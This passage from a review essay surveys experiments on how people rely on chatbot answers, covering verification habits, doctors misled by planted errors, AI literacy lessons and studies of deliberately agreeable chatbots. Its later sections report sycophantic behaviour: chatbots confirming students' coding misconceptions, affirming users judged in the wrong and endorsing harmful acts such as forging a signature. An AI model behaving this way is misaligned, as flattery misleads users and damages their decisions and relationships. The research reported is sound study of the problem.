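This is surprising because 2.9 is almost exactly the right factor for a model with 75% accuracy, and 5.0 is too high. But an average can be right when the individual judgements behind it are wrong. If one person becomes nearly certain that the model is right and another nearly certain that it is wrong, their average may look sensible, but one of them will score very badly. The group without arguments mostly deferred to the model, which worked well because the model usually answered these questions correctly. Recchia and colleagues point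 out that the comparison might come out differently with a less reliable model.

Reading both sides seems to have reduced overreliance by making people less willing to follow the model, without making them much better at judging when to follow it. The result also depends on how well the model can argue for the wrong answer. If it could argue well for any answer, the reader would have two good arguments and no way to choose between them.

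### Research that favours the first answer

Participants in the first experiment could consult only the model. In the second, Recchia and colleagues let people look things up and chose more committed participants. These were 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 per question. For each question, they gave a probability, read an answer written by GPT-4, gave a new probability, spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, and gave a final probability. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a checklist written by GPT-4.

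As reported earlier, researching the model's answers online made participants more confident in them, including the wrong ones. This suggests that participants misjudged what they found. Online research will sometimes mislead anyone, but on average it should lower people's confidence in wrong answers if they correctly judge what they find.

One of the Lojban questions shows how confidence could rise anyway. Participants had to choose the better of two translations of a sentence about being able to do nothing but cry at a funeral. The translations differed in only one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4's answer also explained the opening phrase, which meant "At the funeral, I" and was the same in both. A participant who looked up that phrase and found that GPT-4 had translated it correctly would have learned nothing about which answer was right, but might well have trusted GPT-4 more. The list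 of things to check included this phrase as a medium priority.

The researchers suggest that participants did something like this, counting support for any of the model's claims as support for its conclusion. That would be confirmation bias, and the pattern persisted among the 39 participants who could earn an extra $15 for each right answer. Another possibility is that the web pages misled participants. GPT-4 had learned from similar text, so the same kind of source could have led both the model and the reader to the wrong answer. A large group researching the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment did not include one.

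It did include a small one. Ten people worked without AI and got 73% right on average, compared with 74% for those who saw GPT-4's answers and 73% for those who also had the list. Their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points instead of 4 for people who saw the answers alone. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main experiment, and another two scored only 50% and 58%. If everyone had an independent 74% chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 6 points. A spread of 4 suggests that most people who saw GPT-4's answers adopted them, which pulled both the strongest and the weakest researchers towards the model's own score. (Some questions being easier than others would also narrow the spread.)

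The list of things to check did not help. In the first wave of 67 participants, those who had the list got 72% right, compared with 74% for those without it, and in the second wave there was no significant difference. The list made people less inclined to move towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but no less inclined when it was wrong. The list may have been poor, since experts thought only about 40% of its suggestions would help a layperson's research.

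### How an earlier success may have come about

These results are less encouraging than the earlier success of people working with a model, which Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported in 2022 and Recchia and colleagues reanalysed. On the general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right, both in the original data and in a replication. We would expect the opposite if participants had succeeded by questioning the model closely.

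This finding fits the idea that participants answered what they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, since neither takes much conversation. But it doesn't prove the idea, because people may also talk longer when a question is hard or when the model has said something strange. The idea also doesn't explain why people and the model together did well on a second set of questions, about long texts, where the two may have had different strengths.

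Participants' prior beliefs help explain the difference between the experiments. On Recchia's questions, participants knew little that the model didn't. Before the conversation, they were right 55% of the time, and only 60% of the time when they thought they were doing better than guessing. A participant who knows that little and overrules a model that is right 75% of the time will usually be making a mistake.

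Both models in Recchia's experiments date from 2023. GPT-3.5 tended to stick to a mistake within a conversation, but many participants who caught its errors did so by asking targeted questions that drew out contradictions. A newer model that is wrong less often, and more consistent when it is wrong, would raise the accuracy of people who defer to it but give people who cross-examine it fewer contradictions to find.

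### Who checks, and who never does

Recchia's second experiment required everyone to do research, but *The Decision to Verify*, by Mert Yazan, Frederik Situmeang and Suzan Verberne, examines who does so by choice. The researchers gave 199 people six factual questions, each with four options and a chatbot's answer already on the page. The chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was right on three questions and wrong on three, and the arrangement of right and wrong answers varied between participants. Participants could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, whereas earlier research had relied on people's own reports of whether they had checked.

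Most of the 199 people either always or never opened ordinary websites; 82 did so for all six questions and 63 for none. Whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong had no detectable effect on whether they opened one (p = 0.92), and the question itself didn't seem to matter either. People who reported more trust in chatbots were much less likely to open an ordinary website or consult another AI tool, but more likely to ask the same chatbot further questions.

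People can't be expected to check only the wrong answers, because they don't know which ones are wrong. But some signs of error should be visible, such as a source that doesn't quite match the question, and these apparently prompted nobody to check. Opening more ordinary websites was not associated with higher accuracy, but consulting more AI tools was. Ordinary searching may have been less useful here than usual, because the researchers chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results.

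The researchers treat trust as an attitude people brought with them, but they measured it after the sixth question. A person who had checked every answer and found three of them wrong might well report less trust, in which case checking would have lowered trust, rather than low trust leading to checking. The recorded behaviour makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. If finding errors had prompted people to check, they would have started partway through, and fewer people would have checked either none of the answers or all six.

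For half of the participants, the chatbot gave the same answers in a warmer style, opening with "Amazing question!" and adding emojis. This roughly doubled the odds that they would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). The estimated effect on right answers was nearly as large and only just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057), though *The Decision to Verify* emphasises the increase in agreement with errors. Across all answers, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.077). Warmth may therefore make people slightly more likely to agree with an answer, right or wrong, but the evidence for this is modest. The warmer style had no detectable effect on checking. Participants also found the version meant to be neutral somewhat warm, rating it 4.8 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.7 for the warmer one.

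### Predicting where the chatbot will fail

If users could predict which questions are hard for a chatbot, they could focus their doubts on its answers to those questions. Participants in *The Decision to Verify* rated how difficult they thought each question was for the chatbot. Of everything the researchers measured, this rating best predicted whether participants agreed with the chatbot.

In the researchers' statistical model, a rating one standard deviation higher cut the odds of agreeing with the chatbot by about 84%, while a correct answer from the chatbot only tripled them. People who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot were more likely to be right when it was wrong, but much less likely to be right when it was right. Across all the questions, people who doubted the chatbot more were slightly less accurate (p = 0.03).

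Participants' sense of which questions chatbots tend to get wrong did not help them judge the answers here, and may have hurt. The experiment randomly assigned some participants a right answer and others a wrong answer to the same question, so knowing which topics are hard for chatbots could not have told anyone whether a particular answer was wrong. Such knowledge could be more useful with real chatbots, whose errors do cluster on certain kinds of question.

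Another problem is that participants gave the rating after choosing their answer. Someone who had just rejected the chatbot's answer may have concluded that the question was hard for it. If so, the rating is partly a result of the disagreement it seems to predict. A cleaner experiment would collect the rating before showing any answer, along with the participant's own initial answer, which *The Decision to Verify* did not record.

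Without participants' first answers, we also can't tell why those who said they were familiar with a topic were more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong. One question asked which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. The right answer was bottlenose dolphins, but the chatbot answered Asian elephants. A participant who half-remembered reading about elephants and mirrors might feel familiar with the topic and take the wrong answer as confirmation, in which case prior belief, rather than trust in the chatbot, would explain the agreement. It is equally possible that familiarity made people feel no need to look closely.

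### Belief against expectation

In Recchia's first experiment, the conversation multiplied the odds in favour of the model's answer by 3.8. Someone would therefore have needed to be at least 79% sure of the other answer beforehand to keep preferring it. Few people can have had good grounds for that much confidence about Lojban grammar or the law of evidence, so their expectations of the model, together with the arguments it gave for its answer, decided most of their answers.

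Political questions are different because people already have views they care about, and there is often no agreed answer they could use to judge how reliable the chatbot is. In Sharma's study, participants' views shaped their questions before the chatbot had said anything. Tomaino's participants became somewhat less resistant because they thought arguing was pointless, rather than because they thought the AI was accurate.

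These comparisons are rough because the experiments also differ in topic, payment and model. Recchia and colleagues told everyone the same thing about the model's accuracy, and Yazan and colleagues only measured trust. Of the experiments described here, only Tomaino's randomly varied what participants expected of the machine, specifically whether it could be persuaded. The others are therefore weaker evidence that expectations cause deference than their effect sizes suggest.

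The same data can also show both deference and resistance. Recchia's participants wrongly rejected about 103 right answers and failed to correct 120 wrong ones. Each participant met only one question that the model had got wrong, so we can't tell whether the same people made both kinds of error or whether some were too trusting and others too suspicious. The browsing records suggest that this split between people is common, at least when checking is optional. A group in which half the people check everything and half check nothing has the same average rate of checking as a group in which everyone checks half the time, but the two groups need different help. People who check everything could save time by checking less, while people who check nothing won't see the point of a warning until something persuades them to open another page.

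## Experiments comparing users with more and less domain knowledge

Recchia's participants knew little about contract law or Lojban, so they had few good reasons to overrule the model. A specialist should have more. When a chatbot suggests a diagnosis, a doctor may already know the right one, or may at least know which blood test would settle the question. Knowing about AI is different from knowing the subject. Someone who has learned that language models make things up has a reason to doubt every answer, but can't tell from that alone which ones are wrong.

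### Doctors trained in medicine and in AI

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial conducted in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from GPT-4o alongside ordinary reference material. Half of the participants could see the model's unaltered suggestions, while the other half could see suggestions to which the researchers had added deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each participant was in.

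| | Sound suggestions | Errors in three of six | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Top diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

The averages in the second column include the three cases with sound suggestions. If doctors in that group did as well as the other group on those three cases, their top diagnosis was right about 62% of the time in the cases with flawed suggestions. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary by NEJM Clinician, so the effect on doctors who read the errors was probably larger.

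The trial compared good advice with partly bad advice. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the flawed suggestions were worse for doctors than no suggestions. It also had no untrained group, so it can't show how many mistakes, if any, the 20 hours of training prevented. The result does show that doctors with both medical knowledge and AI training can still be misled by a chatbot's errors. In a later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, cues about the chatbot's accuracy raised the scores of AI-trained doctors by 7.6 points, so training alone had left room for improvement.

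### Experience and wrong advice

To measure how much domain knowledge protects people from wrong advice, researchers need to give the same advice to people with more and less of that knowledge. The clearest comparison comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes in detail. The study did not involve a chatbot. Twenty-seven radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale, after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggested ratings were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

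| Radiologist's experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was right, all three groups gave a different rating about equally often, on roughly a fifth of the mammograms. Experience reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. On the measure of discrimination used earlier, the very experienced radiologists scored at least 0.64 and the inexperienced ones at least 0.50, the score expected from guessing. These scores are minimums because a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion might still have chosen another wrong rating. But even the very experienced radiologists misrated more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion.

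Another review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also reports that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than others do, and that people defer more when an output is harder to check. Experts may therefore be less likely to accept wrong output partly because checking takes them less effort, even when they do not immediately know the answer.

Doctors can also sense that an answer is poor without being able to improve on it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians tended to rate a model's biased answers neutrally or negatively. Yet their own diagnoses often stayed the same or got worse after they read those answers, and seeing the model's reasoning did not help. The size of this effect is very uncertain, since the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from about 6 to almost 5,900.

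### Specialists who gain little from good advice

Knowledge could also lead people to reject right answers. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. The median score was 76% for those with a language model as well as conventional resources and 74% for those with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had it missed most of the improvement it could have brought.

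Some doctors may have overruled good advice, but others may have asked the model a narrower question and never seen the answer it gave when it worked alone. Researchers cannot tell these explanations apart using the scores alone. They would need to read the conversations and count how often a doctor saw the right diagnosis and chose another.

By the earlier rule for two-option questions, a specialist who is rightly 85% sure should overrule a chatbot that is right 75% of the time, but not one that is right 95%. Specialists who learned to overrule an older model may therefore reject too many answers from a newer, more accurate one, even if their own knowledge has not changed.

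### Knowing a subject and feeling familiar with it

Researchers who study chatbots rarely test what their participants know. More often, they ask participants how much they know, or infer it from their job or degree.

*The Impact of AI Generated Content on Decision Making* (Li, Chen and Demartini, 2026) studied 30 university students, half of them in chemical or environmental engineering and the rest in other subjects. Each student gave an opinion on eight issues from the news, read five short texts about each one and could then change their mind. Four of the issues involved chemistry, such as long-lasting industrial chemicals known as PFAS, and four did not, such as banning TikTok. AI wrote some of the texts and people wrote the rest. The researchers did not test the students' knowledge of chemistry.

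Students who rated themselves as more familiar with an issue were less likely to change their opinion. In the statistical model, each additional point of familiarity lowered the odds of a change by about 39%. Whether the issue involved chemistry was not among the significant predictors. The researchers nevertheless conclude that people change their opinions less on specialised topics, because those without the relevant knowledge cannot follow the arguments and keep their first view. If both this and the familiarity result are right, people may keep an opinion because they know a lot or because they know very little, and we cannot tell which from the unchanged opinion alone.

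The sample was also small. PhD students and undergraduates were both much more likely to change their opinions than students on other graduate degrees. This pattern is hard to explain by differences in knowledge, and a few unusual participants could have produced it.

The researchers had checked that all of the texts were accurate, so the chemists had no errors to catch, and the experiment cannot show whether knowing chemistry reduces overreliance. But it suggests that people who feel familiar with a topic are less open to accurate information about it, which would be underreliance if the question had a right answer. In *The Decision to Verify*, by contrast, familiarity was associated with overreliance, so self-rated familiarity is a poor substitute for a test of knowledge.

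In interviews, the students with a chemistry background said that they could check facts quickly. But they too accepted the labels that told them whether a person or an AI had written each text. The researchers had swapped these labels for half of the issues.

### Knowing how to check

Programmers can often test a chatbot's answer by running the code. Soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, researchers asked 12 programmers, eight of whom described themselves as proficient, to judge its answers to questions from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers help each other. The participants missed some of the errors even though they could run code, search the web and read official documentation. They were not allowed to look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT again.

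One reason may be lack of time. The programmers got through an average of five questions in 20 minutes, and for each one they had to assess both ChatGPT's answer and a human's. The kinds of error also matter. When the researchers examined 517 of ChatGPT's answers, they found mistakes in 52%, most commonly from misunderstanding the question. Among the errors in code, only 2% were errors of syntax, which a computer usually reports at once, while 48% were errors of logic. Code with faulty logic can run and still produce the wrong result, so a programmer who only checked that the code ran would have missed many of the mistakes. Today's chatbots write far better code, but they can still make errors of this kind.

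Experts may also check only part of an answer. In *Credible Without Credit*, Peskoff and Stewart (2023) asked ten experts to grade answers from the chatbots ChatGPT and YouChat to questions in their own fields. A neuroscientist judged one answer completely accurate although neither she nor the researchers could find the journal article it cited. She may have recognised the claim as true and seen no need for the reference. A reader without her knowledge would have had to rely on the reference and would not have found it.

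People can learn to check chatbot answers better, at least for a few days. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French school, 76 of whom had attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop explained why language models make mistakes. Pupils then practised predicting whether a prompt would produce a good answer, trying it, evaluating the result and revising the prompt if necessary. Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts lacked information the chatbot needed.

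| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a well-specified prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Used a prompt that lacked information | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using such a prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

Pupils who had attended the workshop used fewer of the poor prompts, with no significant drop in their use of good ones. The difference between these two effects was not significant (p = 0.23), so this is weaker evidence that they could tell good prompts from poor ones than their judgements of the chatbot's replies. Pupils who had attended distinguished more sharply between replies to good prompts and replies to poor ones (p = 0.012). They also got slightly higher marks for their final answers.

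The school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed from the start. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. The main problem with the poor prompts was that they produced generic or incomplete replies, and a pupil who can recognise an incomplete reply may not recognise a false claim stated confidently. With those limits, the experiment suggests that practice in checking can reduce overreliance without much increase in underreliance. Many people never check chatbot answers, however, and this practice cannot help them.

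### Knowing about AI

A much shorter lesson had a different effect in Estonia. Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, randomly gave 36 pupils in their final year of school one of two texts. One briefly introduced ChatGPT. The other, which took about four minutes to read, also explained how it works, its limitations and how to use it well. All the pupils then saw ChatGPT's solutions to eight mathematical puzzles, four of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each one.

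Pupils who had read the longer text accepted 48.7% of the wrong solutions, compared with 55.9% in the other group, a difference that was not significant. They rejected 36.8% of the right solutions, compared with 19.1%, which was significant (p = 0.025). Since half of the solutions were right, the longer text lowered the share of solutions that pupils judged correctly from 62.5% to about 57%. This estimate is rough because the study had 36 pupils, but the results show no sign that the longer text helped them tell right from wrong.

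Doubting ChatGPT was of limited use to the pupils because many could not solve the puzzle themselves. Across both groups, they rejected 69 wrong solutions and then chose their own answer from the remaining options. They chose correctly in 22 cases (32%), about as often as they would have by guessing.

Lessons about AI do not always have this effect. Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from a language model when they have had AI training, perhaps because they learn to get better answers from it. The French workshop combined facts about AI with practice in checking, so we cannot tell which part helped. On current evidence, a short warning about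 AI can increase underreliance, but it is less clear whether it reduces overreliance.

People who consider themselves knowledgeable about AI may also be worse at judging how well they have done. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. They got about 13 right, three more than people who had taken the same test without AI in an earlier study, but overestimated their scores by about four. Those who scored higher on an AI literacy questionnaire were more confident but judged their performance less accurately. A second experiment, in which 452 people were offered payment for assessing themselves accurately, gave similar results.

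The questionnaire measured how people saw themselves. Participants filled it in after finishing the problems, so those who thought they had done well with ChatGPT may have rated their understanding of AI more highly. Overestimating one's score is also a failure of calibration, which doesn't necessarily mean accepting more wrong answers. According to Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse*, most people rarely prompted ChatGPT more than once per question, which would have given even an AI expert little information to judge by.

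Using AI does not make people overconfident in every setting. The 704 participants in *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and on average they predicted too low. People who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by 0.93 questions, and those who had used an ordinary AI assistant by 0.53. The groups did not differ significantly in prediction error or in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

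### Looking for the curse of knowledge

The older psychology experiments suggested three predictions about chatbots. One is that knowing the answer makes an error seem easier to catch. Direct tests of these predictions are hard to find and may not exist yet.

One such test would show a reference answer to half of the evaluators, chosen at random, and ask all of them how many ordinary users would notice a chatbot's mistake. Researchers who plant errors are in the same position as the evaluators who see the reference answer. According to the registration of the physicians' trial, as listed by MedPath, the planned errors are subtle but "should be identifiable by trained doctors". Puppart and Aru likewise chose wrong solutions whose errors they thought pupils should detect through critical evaluation, and pupils accepted 52% of them. The curse of knowledge may have influenced these expectations,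 but neither team gave a figure for how many people would catch the errors, so there is no forecast to compare with the results. Asking researchers for a forecast before each experiment would take little effort.

A second test would ask experts to predict which errors novices will catch. Peskoff and Stewart touched on this question. Their experts rated the chatbots' answers 4.5 out of 5 for coherence on average, but placed only 111 of the 200 answers in the top two categories for accuracy and 38 in the bottom two. The researchers remark that such uniform coherence makes it hard for a non-expert to pick out the correct information, but they did not test this with non-experts. The curse of knowledge would lead them to expect too much of non-experts, yet their remark suggests they expected non-experts to struggle.

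Nobody seems to have tested whether experts read missing details into a vague answer, either. Experts' existing grades for chatbot answers can't settle this, because experts apply different standards. When Peskoff and Stewart's opera expert asked whether Maria Callas was American, ChatGPT said no, adding that she was born in New York to Greek parents, and YouChat said yes. The expert gave the answers 1 and 2 out of 5 for accuracy, which doesn't suggest a generous reading.

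The nearest experiment concerns teaching. In *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) asked people with no experience of tutoring mathematics to reply to pupils' mistakes. Some received guidance that expert tutors had given in interviews, and others received guidance that GPT-4o had worked out from examples of expert and novice replies. The novices with GPT-4o's guidance came closer to the experts' standard. GPT-4o also scored the replies, which might favour its own guidance, although experienced tutors rated a sample as a check. The result fits the idea that experts have trouble saying what a beginner needs to hear. They may leave things out because they misjudge what beginners know, but they may also do so because they cannot describe their own skill.

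### Models that misjudge what people find hard

Researchers also use "curse of knowledge" to describe how language models behave. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from medical, English and American college admission exams, with the correct answers, and asked how difficult each question was. The researchers compared the models' estimates with data from real students.

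The average correlation between the models' difficulty rankings and those based on students' results was 0.28, where 1 would mean the same order. GPT-5 scored 0.34, lower than the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. The advanced models tended to rate the questions as easier than students found them. One reason may be that how hard a question is for people is only loosely related to how hard it is for models. Of the third of medical questions that students found hardest, 70.4% were answered correctly by more than 90% of the models.

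Telling a model to act as a weak student made little difference to its accuracy. GPT-5 got 94.6% of the medical questions right without the instruction and 93.9% with it. Averaging its difficulty estimates across several such roles raised its correlation to 0.47, but Li and colleagues think this came from evening out random variation, since the models did not convincingly imitate students of different abilities.

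This resembles the human curse of knowledge, but the experiment did not test for the same effect. Fischhoff and Camerer compared people who knew an answer with similar people who did not. Li and colleagues showed every model the correct answer, so they could not measure how much knowing it changed the estimates. More knowledgeable models were also not consistently worse at the task. Llama2-7B, which got fewer than half of the exam questions right, had a correlation of 0.04, far below GPT-5's. A model may need to understand a question fairly well before it can judge how difficult it is.

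Li and colleagues also conclude that models cannot predict which questions they will get wrong, because the models' difficulty estimates barely separated the questions they answered correctly from those they got wrong (0.56 on average, on the measure of discrimination used earlier). But the models were estimating difficulty for students. A model could correctly rate a question as hard for students and still predict that it would answer correctly itself. Asking the model how likely its own answer is to be right would be a fairer test.

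## Experiments with deliberately agreeable chatbots

Participants who know a subject have a fair chance of noticing chatbot errors that researchers chose in advance. A sycophantic chatbot repeats mistakes the user already believes, which that user is least likely to notice. To measure the effect of this agreement, researchers instruct one chatbot to agree with people and another to be more critical, then compare the people who talk to each.

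The kind of agreement a chatbot gives affects what an experiment with it can show. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) distinguish factual agreement from what they call social sycophancy. Factual agreement means endorsing a claim that someone could check, such as "Nice is the capital of France". Social sycophancy means affirming the user's actions, point of view or self-image. A chatbot can do one without the other. If a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot replies "You did what's right for you", it contradicts the user's statement but still affirms the user.

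When a chatbot agrees with a false claim, researchers can count how many people accept the error. A question such as whether someone owes their sister an apology has no established correct answer, so researchers cannot calculate a rate of overreliance. They can only measure how the conversation changes people's views and what people think of the chatbot.

### Confirming a beginner's mistakes

In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates who knew only the basics of machine learning to repair two machine-learning programs, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted wine quality. Each program contained four planted mistakes. The students wrote down what they thought was wrong, then had 10 to 15 minutes to improve the program with a chatbot's help. Every student used an agreeable chatbot for one program and a more critical one for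 the other.

Both chatbots ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Before each reply, another model that had seen the solutions gave the chatbot a list of the student's likely misconceptions. The agreeable chatbot had instructions to support the student's beliefs. The critical one had no such instructions and usually corrected the listed misconceptions.

The researchers scored each repaired program by how much of the possible improvement it achieved, with 0% meaning no better than the faulty version and 100% meaning as good as a version with all four mistakes fixed. Students averaged 49% with the critical chatbot and 5% with the agreeable one. The 5% average was not significantly different from 0%.

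Students asked the two chatbots a similar number of questions that contained a misconception, and they acted on the advice about equally often. But overreliance took up 47% of their work with the agreeable chatbot and 3% with the critical one. Students trusted the agreeable chatbot no more than the critical one, but its advice was worse, so the same trust led to worse results. One student asked it a misguided question, received irrelevant code that seemed to confirm the idea, and spent several exchanges trying to get that code to run. The student said afterwards, "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot."

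Before and after each task, students also rated 12 statements about the program from −100 (certainly false) to 100 (certainly true). The critical chatbot moved their confidence towards the truth, mainly by correcting wrong beliefs, while the agreeable one made no significant difference. The number of statements students rated on the correct side of zero did not differ significantly between the chatbots, so the critical chatbot mostly changed how sure students were. Its effect was smaller for students who used chatbots a lot, but 24 students are too few to estimate how much smaller.

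Students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. In interviews, only 7 of the 24 described a difference related to agreement. Bo and colleagues report that 71% did not notice the sycophancy, but this includes five students who noticed some other difference, such as the formatting or the depth of the explanations. Students did think they had improved the program more with the critical chatbot. Some blamed themselves for the difference, so the poorer result gave them no reason to suspect the agreeable chatbot. One of them thought it had been less useful because their own questions were uninformed.

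Correction did not always work either. The critical chatbot correctly told one student that the income program was overfitting, meaning that it had learned quirks of its training data that would not hold for new cases. The student ignored the advice and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because it had insisted on this, an example of belief-based trust when the belief is wrong.

Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their two chatbots may exaggerate the effect of sycophancy. The critical one had a helper that had seen the solutions, so it probably corrected students better than an ordinary chatbot would. The researchers also encouraged students to start from their own theories, because in earlier trials open questions such as "tell me what's wrong with the code" had made the two chatbots behave alike. Users might therefore guard against sycophancy by asking an open question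 before mentioning their own theory. Every student used a chatbot, so the experiment cannot show whether the agreeable one was worse than no help.

### Flattery that people see through

Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, found that sycophancy lowered trust. She asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Participants gave an initial and a final answer to each question. In between, they had to consult a chatbot on the first question and could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half had the standard ChatGPT and half a version instructed to agree with whatever they said.

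Of the 50 people with the standard ChatGPT, 47 used it and followed its answers on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version. Self-reported trust in language models rose in the standard group and fell in the agreeable group.

This measure of trust is unusual because the agreeable chatbot repeated the participant's own answer, so "following" it meant only consulting it and then keeping that answer. Its replies contained no information about the question, so people who stopped using it lost nothing.

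Carro writes that participants had the opportunity to verify the answers, but the rules barred web searches, books and asking other people. Instead, half of each group learned the correct answer after each question. This was meant to show whether people disliked the flattery itself or only the mistakes it led to.

In the agreeable group, self-reported trust fell significantly among people who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not among those who didn't (p = 0.26). Behaviour differed less: 29 people stayed with the agreeable chatbot throughout, of whom 13 had learned the answers and 16 had not. Of those 16, 15 said its responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 of them said this was because it tended to agree with them. Some people can therefore recognise flattery without being told the answers, and may still go along with it when little is at stake.

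Carro also describes the flattery as highly exaggerated, and many participants attributed it to the customised version or the prompt rather than to chatbots in general. She excluded 70 people, 41% of those who took part, partly because the agreeable chatbot sometimes gave accurate answers when it was meant to agree. Only the group using that chatbot could lose people for this reason, so the remaining participants in each group may not have been comparable.

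Obvious flattery may be what puts people off. In an experiment with 224 people, reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot that changed its position to match theirs lost trust if it also complimented them, but gained trust if its tone was neutral. The debugging students met subtler agreement within technical advice they could not easily judge, and most of them missed it.

### Who was in the wrong

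Before studying people's reactions, Cheng and colleagues measured how often 11 models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, affirmed something the user had done or planned to do. They report that the models did so 49% more often than people did. According to Stanford (2026), where several of the researchers work, this figure covers both general requests for advice and posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute.

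On the requests for advice, people affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48 percentage points higher on average. On the Reddit posts, the models affirmed the user in 51% of cases. People never did, because the researchers had selected 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. No percentage increase can turn zero into 51%, so the 49% figure is apparently a gap in percentage points. Half of that gap comes from the Reddit posts, where the selection fixed the human rate at zero.

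A third set contained 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. The models endorsed the action in 47% of the replies that took a clear side. A typical model took a clear side in only about 1,400 replies, so it explicitly endorsed roughly a tenth of all the actions, which is still a worrying number.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of four disputes taken from the Reddit forum. The forum had judged the person in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken their side. Participants read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or disapproved of it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an affirming or a disapproving chatbot over eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored with affirming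 replies than with disapproving ones, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | People | Felt they were in the right | Willing to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or neutral style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when the conflict was real, probably because people know far more about their own quarrels than a chatbot can tell them. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had read affirming replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read disapproving ones.

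Neither a warmer style nor a label saying the reply came from an AI made a significant difference to either judgement. People who believed the same reply came from an AI trusted it less, rated its quality lower and were less inclined to ask again, but it influenced them just as much. Telling people that advice comes from a machine is therefore unlikely to protect them from this kind of agreement.

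Participants rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than the disapproving ones. They also reported 6% to 9% more trust in the affirming chatbot and were 13% more inclined to return to it. Many described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Participants who thought the adviser more objective were also more affected by its agreement.

It is harder to say how many of these people were misled. In the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict is a rough standard, and the affirming reply moved people away from it. But nobody knows who was at fault in the real conflicts. Some of the participants who became surer of themselves were presumably right, and would have been wrong to apologise.

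The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, so it is unclear whether affirmation made people feel more justified, disapproval made them feel less so, or both. Cheng and colleagues had tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval. A chatbot that avoids taking sides may therefore have some of the same effect as one that flatters.

### Opinions on political questions

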